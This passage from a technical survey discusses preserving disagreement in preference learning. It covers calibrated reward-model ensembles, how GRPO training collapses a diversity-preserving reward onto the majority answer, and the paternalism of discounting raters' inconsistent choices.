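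A developer could train a separate language model on each reward function, then show users answers from all of them, let each user pick a model, or draw a model at random for each request, using the weights as probabilities. With random draws, 70% of answers would be detailed. Training one language model on a single reward model, with a scale of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.5, would make 84% of answers detailed if the starting model gave both kinds equally often.

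Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt, but an approximate one can be small. Imagine drawing $k$ people at random and giving each person's reward function a weight of $1/k$. On a pair where a share $p$ of people prefer the first response, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}.$$

Some ensemble of 25 reward functions has an average squared error of at most 0.01. The proof shows that such an ensemble exists, but not how to find it, because nobody observes a person's full reward function. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing reward functions that represent extreme views need not damage calibration much.

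In practice, they train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, readjust the weights and repeat. They built ensembles of eight models from Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, a set of Reddit summaries and PersonalLLM, which uses existing reward models in place of people. Ensembles of just two to four models had a lower squared error on new prompts than the best possible single deterministic reward, and the improvement tapered off at about six. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another, though they differed least on the Reddit summaries.

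The benchmark is weak because a deterministic reward has to predict that everyone prefers the same response, so its squared error on a 70–30 split is at least 0.09. A Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 0.85 can predict the same split without error. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble predicts votes better than an ordinary reward model. The ensemble's advantage is that each of its reward functions represents a coherent view, which can persist through language model training.

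The method also reverses the usual assumption by giving each person a fixed preference on every pair, so it treats all variation in the votes as disagreement. If everyone wants correct answers but 27% of raters miss an error, a calibrated ensemble would give a weight of 0.27 to reward functions that prefer the wrong answer. A system that drew from the ensemble at random would then sometimes give the wrong answer, even though nobody wants it. Such ensembles therefore suit questions of taste much better than questions of fact.

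#### Losing disagreement in training

Even a reward designed to preserve disagreement can fail at the next step. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, trained a nine-billion-parameter model to match the distribution of people's answers to opinion questions. The type of reward they analyse is easiest to follow with two sampled answers. Let $t(y)$ be the share of people who give answer $y$. Each sampled answer earns $2t(y)$, minus 1 if the two answers are the same. The penalty should stop the model from always giving the most popular answer. But GRPO compares the two rewards with each other, and

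$$r_1 - r_2 = 2t(y_1) - 2t(y_2).$$

The penalty is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and training favors the majority answer every time. On the opinion questions, the model's squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 after. A corrected method, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group's total reward, reduced the error to 0.08.

Larger groups only partly solve the problem. Under the formula Gao and colleagues derive, a 70–30 split in opinion becomes 100–0 with groups of four and 97–3 with groups of eight, and it approaches 90–10 as groups grow without limit.

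### Paternalism

Discounting choices that seem unreliable can be criticized as paternalistic, because the modeller decides that some people don't know what they want, and those people usually have no chance to object. This criticism is strongest when the discount depends on what a person chose, as in the method by Horter and colleagues, where a language model judges whether the chosen response reflects a bias. A discount based on inconsistency can also favor one side. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the average harmfulness rating rose. They leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

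Taking every choice at face value also introduces errors. Someone who rates the same dangerous request as harmful in one wording and harmless in another has given conflicting ratings, and a model cannot follow both. Fixing the scale at 1 also assumes that all raters' choices are equally noisy. If a hurried rater values the better response 1 unit more than the other but has a scale of 0.5, a model with the fixed scale will estimate the difference as only 0.5. The rater might reasonably object that this treats the effect of a short deadline as a lack of concern.

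The two sides may also have different models in mind. When everyone shares one reward function, assuming a low scale for a person reduces their influence on pairs that more consistent people also judge. When each group has its own rewards, assuming a low scale for a group increases its influence. In the two-group example, lowering the first group's assumed scale from 1 to 0.5 raises its inferred preference for A from 0.5 to 1. This narrows A's average deficit from 0.75 to 0.5. The tie also requires assuming a scale of 2 for the second group.

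Shirali and colleagues recommend averaging people's rewards, but they call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Deciding which choices count as mistakes is also a social and policy question, though here a developer can consult the raters. If raters change their choice after seeing a reference answer and say they prefer the new one, correcting the original follows their own standards, but if they keep their original choice, a developer who discounts it is overruling them.
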